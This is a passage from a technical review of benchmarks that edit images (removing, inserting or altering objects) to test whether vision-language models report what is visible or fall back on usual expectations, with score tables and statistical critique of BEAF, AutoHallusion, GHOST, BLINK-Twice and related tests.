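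Moon and colleagues contrast LLaVA-1.5-13B's ordinary accuracy on BEAF, 74.9%, with its True Understanding of 24.3%. Part of the gap exists because getting two answers right is harder than getting one right. If a model were right 75% of the time on each image and its errors were independent, it would get both right in 56% of cases. The rest of the gap comes from the other questions. "No" is the correct answer to 68.2% of all the questions in BEAF, so a program that always said "no" would score less than seven points below LLaVA-1.5-13B.

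Removed objects are also far harder for the model than objects that were never in the photograph. If each edited image has one question about its removed object, the model's precision and recall imply that it correctly answered "no" to about 70% of questions about objects that were never there. It did so for only 28% of questions about removed objects. One reason may be that a removed object belonged in the scene, whereas an absent object picked from POPE may fit it less well. Another is that LaMa may have left traces, which could suggest to a model that something used to be there. BEAF's scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

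Some evidence suggests that the problem is not specific to LaMa. On BEAF, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" for 61% of removed objects. In 2026, Lan and colleagues used Gemini 3 to replace objects with unrelated ones, and LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" in 63% of cases. The rates are nearly equal even though the two methods would leave different traces in the images.

### What guessing would score

The table compares the six models BEAF tested, all now obsolete, with programs that ignore the image. Accuracy covers all questions in the dataset. All numbers are percentages except F1, which runs from 0 to 100.

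| | Accuracy | TU | IG | SBp | SBn | ID | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 31.8 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "no" | 68.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 33.3 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 71.5 | 11.1 | 0.3 | 84.4 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 19.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.9 | 24.3 | 0.2 | 72.0 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 38.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 69.1 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 72.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 | 38.8 |
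| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.7 | 32.6 | 0.1 | 61.3 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 48.5 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 82.0 | 33.5 | 0.6 | 51.3 | 14.6 | 5.2 | 49.5 |
| Shikra-7B | 84.5 | 52.7 | 0.4 | 31.2 | 15.7 | 5.7 | 67.6 |

A program that always answers yes gets every original image right and every edited image wrong, so its True Understanding is zero. Its Indecision is also zero, the best possible value, which is why the overall score combines Indecision with True Understanding.

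Random guessing has a (1/2)^k chance of getting k independent yes/no answers all right, which is 50% for one answer, 25% for two and 6.25% for four. Each NaturalBench group has four answers because it combines two images with two questions, and each question has opposite correct answers for the two images. A model that gets 30% of these groups completely right is therefore well above chance, while 30% on BEAF's pairs is only slightly above it.

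For pairs like BEAF's, 25% is also the highest expected score for any program that ignores the image and answers each question separately. If the program answers "yes" with probability q, it gets both answers right with probability q(1 − q), which is highest when q is one half. A program that answers "yes" 90% of the time would get only 9% of the pairs right.

The limit holds only if the two images are shown in separate conversations. If both appear in the same one, a model can use the fact that the answers must differ, say "yes" to one and "no" to the other, and get both right half the time. If the original always comes first, it can get both right every time without using the images.

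LLaVA-1.5-13B's True Understanding score is slightly below chance, but the model was not guessing at random. Random guessing would get both answers wrong in 25% of pairs and change half of the answers about untouched objects. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, those figures were 0.2% and 6.4%. It mostly recognised what was in the original image, then kept answering "yes" after the object was removed. A paired score near chance can come from random answers or from a bias toward one answer, so all four combinations of right and wrong answers are worth reporting.

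Both 13B models had lower True Understanding than the 7B models from the same families because they said "yes" to more of the removed objects. Shikra did best. Moon and colleagues suggest this was because its training included object locations, which could help a model judge whether something is there. This is plausible, but Shikra was also more inclined to say "no", and it missed 16% of the objects in the original images, against 4% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. It was right about 68% of the edited images, but in 15.7% of all pairs it had also said "no" to the original, and those pairs earn no credit.

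High scores on ordinary visual questions did not guarantee a high score on BEAF. mPLUG-Owl2 scored 79.4% on VQA v2, the best of the three 7B models with a reported result, but had the lowest True Understanding score of all the 7B models. With so few models, this is only weak evidence of a trend.

The models also failed outside yes/no questions. In one example, they described a photograph as having people in the background, and they continued to mention people after LaMa had removed every person. Moon and colleagues suspect the image encoder. They used CLIP, whose encoder many of these models use, to score how well the cropped region where the object had been matched the phrase "a photo of" that object. Removing the object lowered the average score only from 53.7 to 47.9, but it's hard to say whether 47.9 is high without a score for regions that never contained the object.

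### Removed objects and newer models

Nobody appears to have published True Understanding scores for the leading proprietary models of 2026, or tested them on MERLIM. The latest version of MERLIM adds GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. In *Poison as Cure*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran BEAF on eight models to find out whether adding optimised noise to an image reduces hallucination. The eight include Qwen2-VL, InternVL2 and DeepSeek-VL2, which newer models have since replaced.

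*See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results on BEAF's images, for two small open-weight models. Given high-resolution images, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered "no" for 82.1% of the removed objects and InternVL3.5-8B for 61.9%, compared with 28% for the earlier LLaVA-1.5-13B. InternVL3.5-8B still scored below Shikra, a 2023 model, which reached 68% but missed more of the objects that were there.

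Ding and colleagues don't report True Understanding, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 86.5% of a subset of questions about objects before and after removal. If half of these questions concern the original images, it made 27 errors per 100 pairs. At worst, each error falls in a different pair, which leaves 73 pairs with two correct answers. True Understanding can't exceed accuracy on the edited images. If the subset is typical, Qwen3-VL-8B's score would be between about 73% and 82%, and InternVL3.5-8B's between 56% and 62%, both far above chance.

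When these models failed, context was sometimes clearly the cause. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step before answering lowered its accuracy on the subset from 84.1% to 79.7% with low-resolution images, and most of the answers that became wrong were about removed objects. In one case, the model saw a mounted police officer and inferred that there was a horse, although the horse had been removed from the image.

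The researchers also asked the models to draw a box around every instance of the object. Sometimes a model drew a box on the edited image where the object had been, which Ding and colleagues call a ghost box. When InternVL3.5-8B drew any box for a removed object, it then answered "no" in only 8.4% of cases, compared with 46.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. A ghost box could come from context, such as a rider's position showing where the horse must have been, or from a trace of the inpainting. Even when InternVL3.5-8B correctly drew a box on the original image and none on the edited one, it gave the same answer for both images 22% of the time.

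*MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the leading models of 2026 a related test, in which only part of the object is missing. Luo, Guo and colleagues took photographs of ordinary objects and removed one part that each object needs to work, such as the spout of a kettle or the vertical stabiliser of an aircraft. They edited 64% of the 452 items with Nano Banana 2, a generative image editor, and the rest with a manual eraser. The question was whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. Each model received the original and the edited image in separate calls.

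Nine models answered 94–100% of the originals correctly but only 40–70% of the edited images. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best with 70.1%, followed by Qwen3.8 Omni Flash with 60.4% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 54.2%. GPT-6.1 Sol got 46.9%, and on 35.6% of the edited images it answered that the missing part was clearly visible. Three human annotators' individual answers were correct 98% of the time, but the same people's answers had decided which images needed further editing. The models made so few mistakes on the originals that the share of pairs with both answers correct must be almost the same as the accuracy on the edited images, or about 47% for GPT-6.1 Sol. A program that ignored the image could expect to get at most 25% of pairs right, as on BEAF.

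Luo and colleagues also asked five of the models to list every part they could see, without saying which part mattered. MERLIM's listing task is similar, but Luo and colleagues checked only whether the list named the removed part, which avoids the problem with precision. The part was missing from 51–80% of the lists for edited images. For 10–14% of the original images, models also left out parts that were there, and subtracting this leaves 40–67%. The five models ranked in the same order as before. The errors therefore don't depend on the question hinting that the part exists by naming it.

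Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 82.1% of BEAF's removed objects but only 29.4% of the missing parts in this test, so these scores do not show that the leading models are worse than Qwen3-VL-8B at noticing what has been removed. The two tests differ in their questions, their editing methods and the strength of the prior. A beach without a surfboard is ordinary, but almost every aircraft in a model's training data had a tail.

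## Choosing edits from the tested model's own answers

Luo and colleagues removed the tail from an image of an aircraft because they judged that models associate aircraft with tails. A tester can instead ask a model what a scene is likely to contain, then make an image that contradicts the answer. Tailoring edits to one model can reveal failures that a fixed set of edits would miss, but it does not show how common those failures are.

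### Asking a model what belongs in an office

*AUTOHALLUSION* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) automated this approach. The tester supplies a short scene description such as "office", the tested model fills in what the room would contain, and the image generator DALL-E 3 draws the scene. An object detector then checks which of the objects are in the picture. A second set of tests starts from 126 COCO photographs instead of generated scenes.

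Next, the program prompts the model's language component with questions about the scene but leaves out the image, so the model has to answer from its priors. For example, a prompt can contain the statement that a room has a monitor, followed by a question about whether it also has a keyboard.

Let C be the set of objects in the scene and q a candidate object. The language component's answer about q, given only that an object c is there, is f(c,q), and y_q is the statement that q is present. The distance d(f(c,q), y_q) is small if the model expects q alongside c, and large if it doesn't. Wu and colleagues define d only loosely, as small when two texts affirm each other. The program uses it to choose an object q* in one of three ways:

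- an unrelated object to insert: q* = argmax_q Σ_c d(f(c,q), y_q)
- the missing half of a usual pair: q* = argmin_q min_c d(f(c,q), y_q)
- an expected object to remove: q* = argmin_q Σ_c d(f(c,q), y_q)

argmax_q is the candidate with the largest value, and argmin_q is the one with the smallest. Suppose the office has a desk, a monitor and a coffee maker, and the distances run from 0 (full confidence that the object is there) to 1 (full confidence that it isn't). The numbers below are invented.

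| Candidate | Given the desk | Given the monitor | Given the coffee maker | Sum | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking pot | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 2.50 | 0.60 |
| Coffee beans | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 1.78 | 0.03 |
| Keyboard | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The cooking pot has the largest sum, so it fits the office worst. The program inserts it and asks whether it is there, and a model that goes by the scene will wrongly say "no". Coffee beans have the smallest single distance, because of their link to the coffee maker. The program inserts a coffee maker without any beans and asks about the beans. The keyboard has the smallest sum, so it fits the room as a whole, and the program removes it and asks whether it is there. In the last two cases the correct answer is "no", and "yes" would be a prior-following error, a wrong answer that matches what is usual instead of what is visible.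 (The paper calls y_q the ground truth, but the beans and the keyboard are absent from the finished images. The formulas pick the right objects only if y_q always means "q is present".)

Only the removals use inpainting, which DALL-E 2 carries out. For the insertions, the program cuts an object out of a separate picture and pastes it into the scene, usually at 200 by 200 pixels in a scene of 1,024 by 1,024, or about 4% of the area. Wu and colleagues chose pasting to ensure that the object would appear intact, but they concede that the results look hand-made. Removing an object seems to have changed the pictures more than pasting one in. Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how much two sets of images differ, was 220 and 364 between the original and inpainted images in the two sets of tests, compared with 120–162 for the insertions.

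### Wrong answers and contradictory answers

The program asks whether objects are present and where they are relative to each other. It asks each question on its own, after the tested model's own caption of the image, and after a mention of a related object. GPT-4V-Turbo, also one of the five tested models, then judges the answers by two criteria.

An answer fails the correctness test if it contradicts what the edit was meant to make true. This test is reliable only if the edit succeeded. If an edit meant to remove a keyboard left half of it on the desk, "yes" would be correct.

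The consistency criterion avoids that problem by comparing the model's answers with each other. In one example, GPT-4V answered that no smartphone was visible. When the question began by mentioning a person in the image, the model answered that the person seemed to be holding one. One of those answers must be false, whatever the picture shows. However, a contradiction doesn't show why the model changed its answer. It may have relied on the introduction, which can contain mistakes from the model's own caption. As with flip rates, a model that always answers "yes" also passes.

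### What the 97.7% counts

Wu and colleagues report that AutoHallusion induced hallucinations with a success rate of 97.7% on generated scenes and 98.7% on COCO photographs. Each figure equals the average of 15 results, one for each combination of five models and three strategies. These results appear to count images. An image is a success if the model answers any question about it wrongly or contradicts itself. At least one result doesn't fit this definition, because LLaVA-1.5's overall rate for removals from COCO photographs is 93.1%, lower than its rate of 97.6% for wrong answers alone.

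Counting images in this way makes the rate far higher than the share of wrong answers. According to the paper, inducing one hallucination took about 2.5 questions on average, which would mean that roughly 40% of questions succeeded. If an image had eight questions and each independently had a 40% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.6⁸ = 98.3%

The number of questions varies and the answers are surely not independent, but a model could answer most questions correctly and still fail on nearly every image. The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. A manual check found that GPT-4V-Turbo judged 92.6% of the questions and answers correctly in the successful cases. If it also marked 7.4% of correct answers as wrong, even a perfect model would fail on 46% of images with eight questions.

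A control experiment with GPT-4V-Turbo is more informative than the headline rates. The program inserted objects that were unrelated to the scene, chosen at random, or suited to the scene. The figures are percentages of images.

| Inserted object | Any failure | Wrong answer about presence |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the scene | 96.0 | 62.0 |
| Random | 98.5 | 50.5 |
| Suited to the scene | 93.0 | 27.5 |

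The overall success rate hardly depends on whether the image contradicts the model's expectations, since even a suitable object led to some failure in 93% of images. But wrong answers about whether an object was present were more than twice as common for unrelated objects as for suitable ones, as one would expect if the model was partly guessing from the scene. Some objects were also hard to see. As unrelated objects grew from 100 to 400 pixels across, the share of images with a wrong answer about presence fell from 78.5% to 43.5%.

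To test whether it matters which model's expectations the program uses, the researchers also gave the other four models images built from GPT-4V-Turbo's expectations. For the two kinds of insertion, the share of images with a wrong answer about presence fell by 9 to 34 percentage points for Gemini Pro Vision, LLaVA-1.5 and miniGPT4, and rose by up to three points for Claude 3. For removals, it changed by less than five points for all four. Insertions were therefore more effective against three of the four models when they were based on the model's own expectations, although the scenes differed as well as the objects.

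Finally, Wu and colleagues assembled a benchmark from the generated examples and scored each answer separately. GPT-4V-Turbo got 66.0% right and Claude 3 got 37.1%, with the other three models in between. These scores come from questions designed to mislead, and the models are long obsolete.

### Searching for a picture that makes a model say "yes"

AutoHallusion selects what to insert or remove before testing whether the edit will work. *GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the tested model's response to guide the edit. It starts from a photograph without a particular object, such as a knife, and searches for a similar image, also without that object, in which the model wrongly detects it. Pixel-noise attacks also change an image to produce a chosen answer, but GHOST's changes are visible. In one image, the edit made a banana's stem look like the edge of a knife.

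The search takes place in an image embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a picture. GHOST uses the embedding from CLIP, which represents pictures and phrases in the same space. The program adjusts the numbers in small steps to reduce this total:

L = −log p("yes") + λ₁ · cos(c, t) + λ₂ · ‖c − c₀‖²

Here c is the current embedding, c₀ is the embedding of the original photograph, and t is the embedding of a description of the knife. The first term falls as the tested model becomes more likely to answer "yes". The second rises if c becomes too similar to t, and the third rises if c moves too far from c₀. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. A small network converts c into the image tokens that the tested model would receive, so the program doesn't have to generate an image at every step.

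Once the probability of "yes" is high enough, a version of Stable Diffusion generates a picture from the embedding. It starts from a partly noised copy of the original photograph, which preserves the layout. The attempt succeeds if an object detector finds no knife in the picture and the tested model still answers "yes". Because the method uses no mask, the diffusion model redraws the whole frame, so the original and the new picture are not an edited pair with one controlled change.

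The researchers chose ten COCO categories. For each category, they started with photographs that didn't contain the object, took the 1,000 that CLIP rated most similar to the object's name, and left out those where the tested model already reported the object. GHOST succeeded on 29.9% of the remaining photographs for Qwen2.5-VL (2,816 of 9,423), 28.1% for LLaVA-v1.6 and 32.4% for GLM-4.1V-Thinking, which reasons before it answers.

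These success rates depend on how many pictures the program can draw for each photograph. For Qwen2.5-VL, the limit was four. The program drew about 31,000 pictures in all, and roughly 9% succeeded. If each picture had an independent 9% chance of success, four attempts would succeed on 31% of photographs, close to the actual rate, and eight would succeed on 53%, even though the model would be no worse.

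Yazdan Parast and colleagues compare GHOST with DASH, an earlier method that found only 99 such images for Qwen2.5-VL among 118,000 COCO photographs. But DASH retrieves real photographs, and its developers designed it to search billions of them, so the comparison mostly shows that misleading pictures are easier to make than to find.

### Whether the object is really absent

Forty people looked at samples of the successful pictures and answered whether the object was there. They said "yes" in 11.0% of votes on the pictures made for LLaVA-v1.6 and 13.7% on those made for Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 91.2% on control pictures that were supposed to contain the object. The study had no control pictures without the object, so it is unclear how many of the "yes" votes on the successful pictures were mistakes and how many were for pictures that did contain the object.

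The correct answer is debatable for some pictures. One began as a photograph of a kitchen, but after the search Qwen2.5-VL described it as the interior of a boat and mentioned a steering wheel. If the picture looks like a ship's cabin, "yes" is a reasonable answer to "Is there a boat in this image?", and a detector that looks for whole boats might not flag the picture.

Mislabelled pictures can't explain most of the results, though, because other models reported the absent object far more often than people did. On the pictures made for Qwen2.5-VL, GPT-4o did so 66.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.6%. On those made for LLaVA-v1.6, the figures were 50.5% and 42.8%. This transfer is useful because the search needs access to a model's internal calculations, which companies don't provide for models like GPT-4o.

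However, GPT-4o's 66.5% error rate is on pictures selected because they had fooled another model. It is hard to tell how much of the transfer comes from the misleading details and how much from the choice of photographs or the redrawing. It would help to know how often GPT-4o said "yes" to the original photographs, and to copies that the same diffusion model had redrawn without any search.

### Changing the feature a model cites

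A model's explanation of its answer can also determine the edit. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) ask a model a question about an image and then ask for its reasons. A language model picks out the visual feature mentioned in the explanation and writes an instruction to change it. An image editor makes the change, and the tested model answers and explains again.

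In one example, the model identified a sport as rugby because the ball was oval. The editor replaced the ball with a round football. The model still answered "rugby" and explained that the ball was oval. The answer might be defensible if the rest of the scene pointed to rugby, but the explanation was now false.

A language model judges the new answer and the new explanation, giving each a score of 1 if it fits the edit and 0 if it doesn't. The product of the two scores is the Counterfactual Consistency Score, so the tested model passes an edit only if both its answer and its explanation fit. The researchers used 120 questions from OK-VQA, a dataset whose questions require outside knowledge, with one edit per question. The table gives the percentage of edits that each model passed.

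| | Answer | Explanation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision-11B | 59.9 | 50.3 | 43.5 |
| Pixtral-12B | 60.5 | 62.2 | 50.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 60.4 | 65.2 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.8 | 62.6 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.2 | 74.3 | 67.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead is uncertain. It scored 67.4% when Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the same family, chose the features and judged the results. When Qwen3-235B did both, the score fell to 55.5%, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score in the table. Changing the image editor changed the score by only two or three points. The 2025 study also had no automatic check that an edit had worked, so a model could lose points for accurately describing a feature that the editor had failed to change.

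The follow-up by Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, adds such a check. A program locates the object to be changed and compares the two images pixel by pixel. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels around the object differ and fewer than 30% of the pixels elsewhere do. The second limit is generous, since over a quarter of the background can change. Still, on 128 edits, the check agreed with one human annotator about 90% of the time and with the other about 95%, while the annotators agreed with each other 87% of the time.

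The new benchmark has 300 questions on everyday knowledge, driving and spatial relations, with up to two successive edits for each. Gemini 2.5 Flash again scored highest of the six models, at 60.0%, and Gemma3-27B scored lowest, at 43.5%. Every model did worst on spatial questions, scoring 22–43%. Over five full runs, Gemini's score averaged 57.8% with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so its lead of about three points over GLM-4.6V could easily be due to chance. The automatic judge's verdict matched the annotators' in 83 of the 88 cases where both annotators agreed. Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026.

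### Whether a pass means the explanation was true

The 2025 version of the test has the judge treat an unchanged answer as a sign of failure. This is too strict when several features support the same answer. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it should still identify a car after an editor removes the headlights. In the other version, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues therefore accept an unchanged answer if other evidence supports it and the new explanation no longer cites the removed feature.

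This rule judges the answer more fairly but is a weaker test of the original explanation. Suppose a model cites a car's headlights as its reason for recognising the car, then cites the tyres once the headlights are removed. It passes because both explanations fit what is visible. Yet the headlights were evidently not necessary for the answer, and the model may have cited them only because cars usually have them. The score measures whether each explanation agrees with the image, so a model can pass with reasons it makes up after answering.

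A change in the answer is better evidence. In another example, a model called a cat a domestic shorthair, citing its coat, and switched to Siamese when the editor gave the cat a Siamese coat. The answer depended on the coat or on something that changed with it. But passing the test doesn't prove that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer, as Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues state.

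Failures are more informative, but they can have more than one cause. When a model describes a ball as oval after an edit has made it round, it may have failed to detect the ball's new shape, or it may have produced a standard explanation for rugby. Either way, its description of the ball is not a reliable report of what is in the picture.

### Finding failures and estimating how common they are

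To estimate how common failures are, a tester has to choose images without regard to whether the model fails on them, and then count every image chosen. Before GHOST's search began, Qwen2.5-VL reported the supposedly absent object in 577 of the 10,000 starting photographs, or 5.8%. This is closer to an ordinary error rate than GHOST's 29.9% figure, although the photographs resembled the object more than most, and some will have contained one that COCO's annotators missed. The 29.9% is the share of the remaining photographs that the search turned into failures. It shows that many photographs the model handles correctly have a close variant that it gets wrong, but it doesn't measure how often anyone would come across such a variant.

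AutoHallusion's headline rates likewise show that failures exist and are easy to produce. Its comparison of unrelated and suitable objects also shows that the scene influences the answers.

Explanation-driven testing comes closer to measuring how often a model fails, because it counts every usable edit whether or not the model fails. But its 300 questions are not a random sample, since the researchers picked them partly because their answers were sensitive to visual changes. The edits also differ between models because they depend on each model's own explanations, and a model that cites a large, obvious feature may have an easier test than one that cites a small detail. A score of 60% is therefore a rate for that model on that procedure, and comparisons between models are only approximate.

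For training, by contrast, a collection of failures can be useful even if it is not representative. *DreamRealm* (Cui, Chai and colleagues, 2026) collects a model's wrong answers and edits each image until the wrong answer becomes right. If a model says that a giraffe is looking right when it is looking left, the editor turns the giraffe's head to the right. The edited image would be worthless as a test without the original, because a model that repeated its mistake would be marked correct.

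Cui and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on edits based on its own mistakes and another on random small edits. The first copy did better on six of eight measures, by 1.5 to 4.7 points, and worse on the other two. A model's own errors therefore seem useful for choosing which edits to train it on, though random edits also helped on most measures.

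## Replacing objects and attributes to contradict what is usual

An image editor that follows written instructions can turn the rugby ball in Ding and colleagues' test into a round football, which LaMa and MAT could not have done. Testers can also use such editors to change a number, a colour, a material or a part, so they can ask about much more than whether an object is present. For example, a tester can give a dog a fifth leg and ask how many legs it has. If the model answers "four", it has given the usual answer, which the tester knew beforehand.

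### From an old answer to a new one

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *BLINK-Twice*, used instructions to reverse the answers to questions about confusing photographs. They collected 345 pictures that are easy to misread, such as one in which a golf ball close to the lens looks enormous. In another, a pair of hands seems to be holding a hamburger but isn't. The edit of that picture went as follows:

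1. The question was "Are the hands holding a hamburger?", and the old answer was "no".
2. A vision-language model read the photograph and the question and wrote an instruction: "Edit the image to show the hands holding a real hamburger."
3. GPT-4o edited the photograph accordingly.
4. The new answer was "yes".

The new answer is based on the editing instruction, so it can be wrong if the editor paints something else. "Yes" would have been wrong, for example, if GPT-4o had put the hamburger on a table beside the hands, so people had to check every result. OpenAI's restrictions on image generation limited Ye and colleagues to 243 edited images, of which they kept 103.

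Here the original image is the misleading one, and the edit makes the first impression correct. A model that relies on first impressions will answer "yes" for both images and be right only about the edited one.

Ye and colleagues score the answers in groups of four, as in NaturalBench. The table gives percentages for some of the 20 models tested, all from 2024 or early 2025.

| | Single questions right | Both right for an image | All four right for a group |
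|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50 | 25 | 6.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.4 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 49.1 | 23.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 57.8 | 35.3 | 15.8 |
| o1 | 60.8 | 39.2 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 57.1 | 35.1 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7 | 47.0 | 26.9 |

Of the 448 images, 345 are unedited, so only the last column depends mainly on the edits. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-4o is about seven of the roughly 100 groups, which could be luck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than random guessing. It answered "no" to 68% of the questions whose correct answer was "no" and to 87% of those whose correct answer was "yes", so the images seem to have pushed it toward wrong answers.

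### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered things whose normal appearance almost everyone knows. For the animal images, o4-mini listed 100 well-known species, and Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg. The researchers kept the 91 pictures that clearly showed a bird with three legs or a mammal with five. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o altered logos. The researchers used code to make the other images, including flags, game boards and optical illusions.

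The test has 464 distinct pictures in three sizes each, for a total of 1,392 images. The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", and the bias rate is the percentage of answers that match the usual one. The researchers ran the main test on five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They later added GPT-5.

| Subject | Pictures | Alteration | Accuracy, five models | Bias rate, five models | Accuracy, GPT-5 |
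|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 91 | One leg added | 2.1 | 94.1 | 4.8 |
| Logos | 69 | Stripes, circles or other elements changed | 6.1 | 93.0 | 15.0 |
| Flags | 40 | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3 | 88.9 | 25.8 |
| Chess and Chinese chess pieces | 48 | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3 | 67.9 | 84.7 |
| Game boards | 28 | One row or column added or removed | 2.3 | 93.5 | 18.2 |
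| Optical illusions | 132 | Half changed so that the answer reverses | 50.9 | 49.1 | 48.5 |
| Patterned grids | 56 | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4 | 43.5 | 18.2 |
| Average | | | 17.1 | 75.7 | 30.7 |

The five models correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered images. This shows that they had learned the usual answers, but not that they could count, since a model can output that a puma has four legs without using the image.

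The average of 17.1% if anything overstates how well the models did, because it includes the illusions. These have yes/no answers and half of them are unaltered, so guessing would score 50% on them. Without the illusions, the five models average 11.4%. On the illusions, they answered 78.0% of the originals and 23.7% of the altered versions correctly, a total of 101.7. A program that ignored the picture and always gave the textbook answer would score 100% and 0%, and no program that ignores the picture can total more than 100 on average.

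GPT-5's average is uncertain. The paper lists identical scores on game boards and patterned grids for both GPT-5 (18.15%) and Grok-4 (8.93%). No whole number of correct answers to the 168 board questions gives 18.15%, so the board figures may be copies of the grid figures. Whether or not they are, more than half of GPT-5's improvement over o4-mini comes from the chess pieces.

### Whether the models cannot count or do not look

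In 94% of the answers about animals, the models gave exactly the usual number. A model that was merely bad at counting would make more varied errors, such as answering three or six for the legs of a five-legged dog. The pattern is good evidence that priors determine what the models answer, though it doesn't show whether a model detected the extra leg and disregarded it or never detected it.

The extra legs are fairly easy to see. Vo and colleagues showed the animals to 78 people for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. People counted the legs correctly on 94% of the altered pictures when they had 2 seconds, and on 50% when they had 0.2 seconds. Moondream-2B, a small model that counts by marking the position of each item, got 74% right.

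When the researchers removed the backgrounds, or redrew the abstract pictures so that they no longer resembled the original subject, the five models' average accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1% and the bias rate fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. The familiar context therefore caused many of the errors. But accuracy rose by only about half as much as the bias rate fell, so the models often replaced the usual answer with another wrong one, probably because they also had trouble counting.

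Vo and colleagues drew the boards and flags with code, so traces left by an image generator can't explain the results on them. The patterned grids raise doubt about whether all the errors come from priors. In these grids, the number of dots or marks in a cell follows a regular pattern, except in one cell. Vo and colleagues invented the grids, so no model had learned facts about them in training, but more than half of the wrong answers still matched what the surrounding cells implied. A model's expectations can come from the rest of the picture as well as from its training.

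### Newer models on the same test

The table below adds later scores from ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) and the results for its successor, *Seed2.0*. CountBench tests ordinary counting. All figures are percentages.

| | Vo and colleagues' test | CountBench |
|---|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4 | 95.5 |
| Seed1.8 | 62.0 | 96.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6 | 97.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.2 | 91.0 |
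| GPT-5.2 High | 28.0 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.1 High | 21.7 | 91.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4 | 90.3 |

The models are within seven points of each other at ordinary counting but 56 points apart on the altered subjects. General counting skill is therefore unlikely to explain the differences, although counting the lines on a Go board is harder than most ordinary counting. How ByteDance raised its scores is unclear. The test has been public since 2025, so ByteDance may have trained on similar pictures.

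These scores are not directly comparable with those in the original study, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.0% rather than 24.3%. They also predate the leading models of late 2026. Still, 77.4% is far above any score Vo and colleagues measured, so vision-language models do not inevitably follow the usual answer.

### Correct, biased and other answers

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, introduced PriVE-Bench, which covers a wider range of changes. It has 1,469 altered images based on 722 originals, in five domains:

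- object existence, where an expected part of an object is missing;
- counting, for example of a bird's wings;
- fashion, where the layout of a logo or monogram differs;
- common objects with an unusual property, such as a colour;
- brain scans in which the tumour comes from a different type of scan.

Apart from the brain scans, the original images are a mix of web pictures and AI-generated ones. The researchers made the edits with GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and asked yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions about each change.

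Suppose an edited bird has three wings and the question is "How many wings does this bird have?" The answer "three" is correct. "Two" is a prior-following error, which Sun and colleagues label "biased". "Four", or a refusal to commit, counts as other. The prior-following error rate (PFER) is the percentage of biased answers:

PFER = 100 · n(biased) / N

N is the number of scorable answers, excluding failed requests. Accuracy and the rate of other answers use the same denominator, so the three percentages add up to 100. A program scores the multiple-choice answers by matching the chosen option. A language model judges the rest from written criteria, without seeing the image.

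The next table gives the results in percent, with each domain weighted equally. The "Correct, originals" column covers the unaltered images, and the other three columns cover the altered ones.

| | Correct, originals | Correct, altered | PFER | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7 | 46.6 | 51.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7 | 40.3 | 58.8 | 0.9 |
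| Gemma-3-12B | 60.9 | 39.7 | 53.9 | 6.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1 | 37.5 | 59.7 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3 | 31.6 | 66.2 | 2.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2 | 30.5 | 61.1 | 8.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8 | 27.5 | 68.6 | 3.8 |

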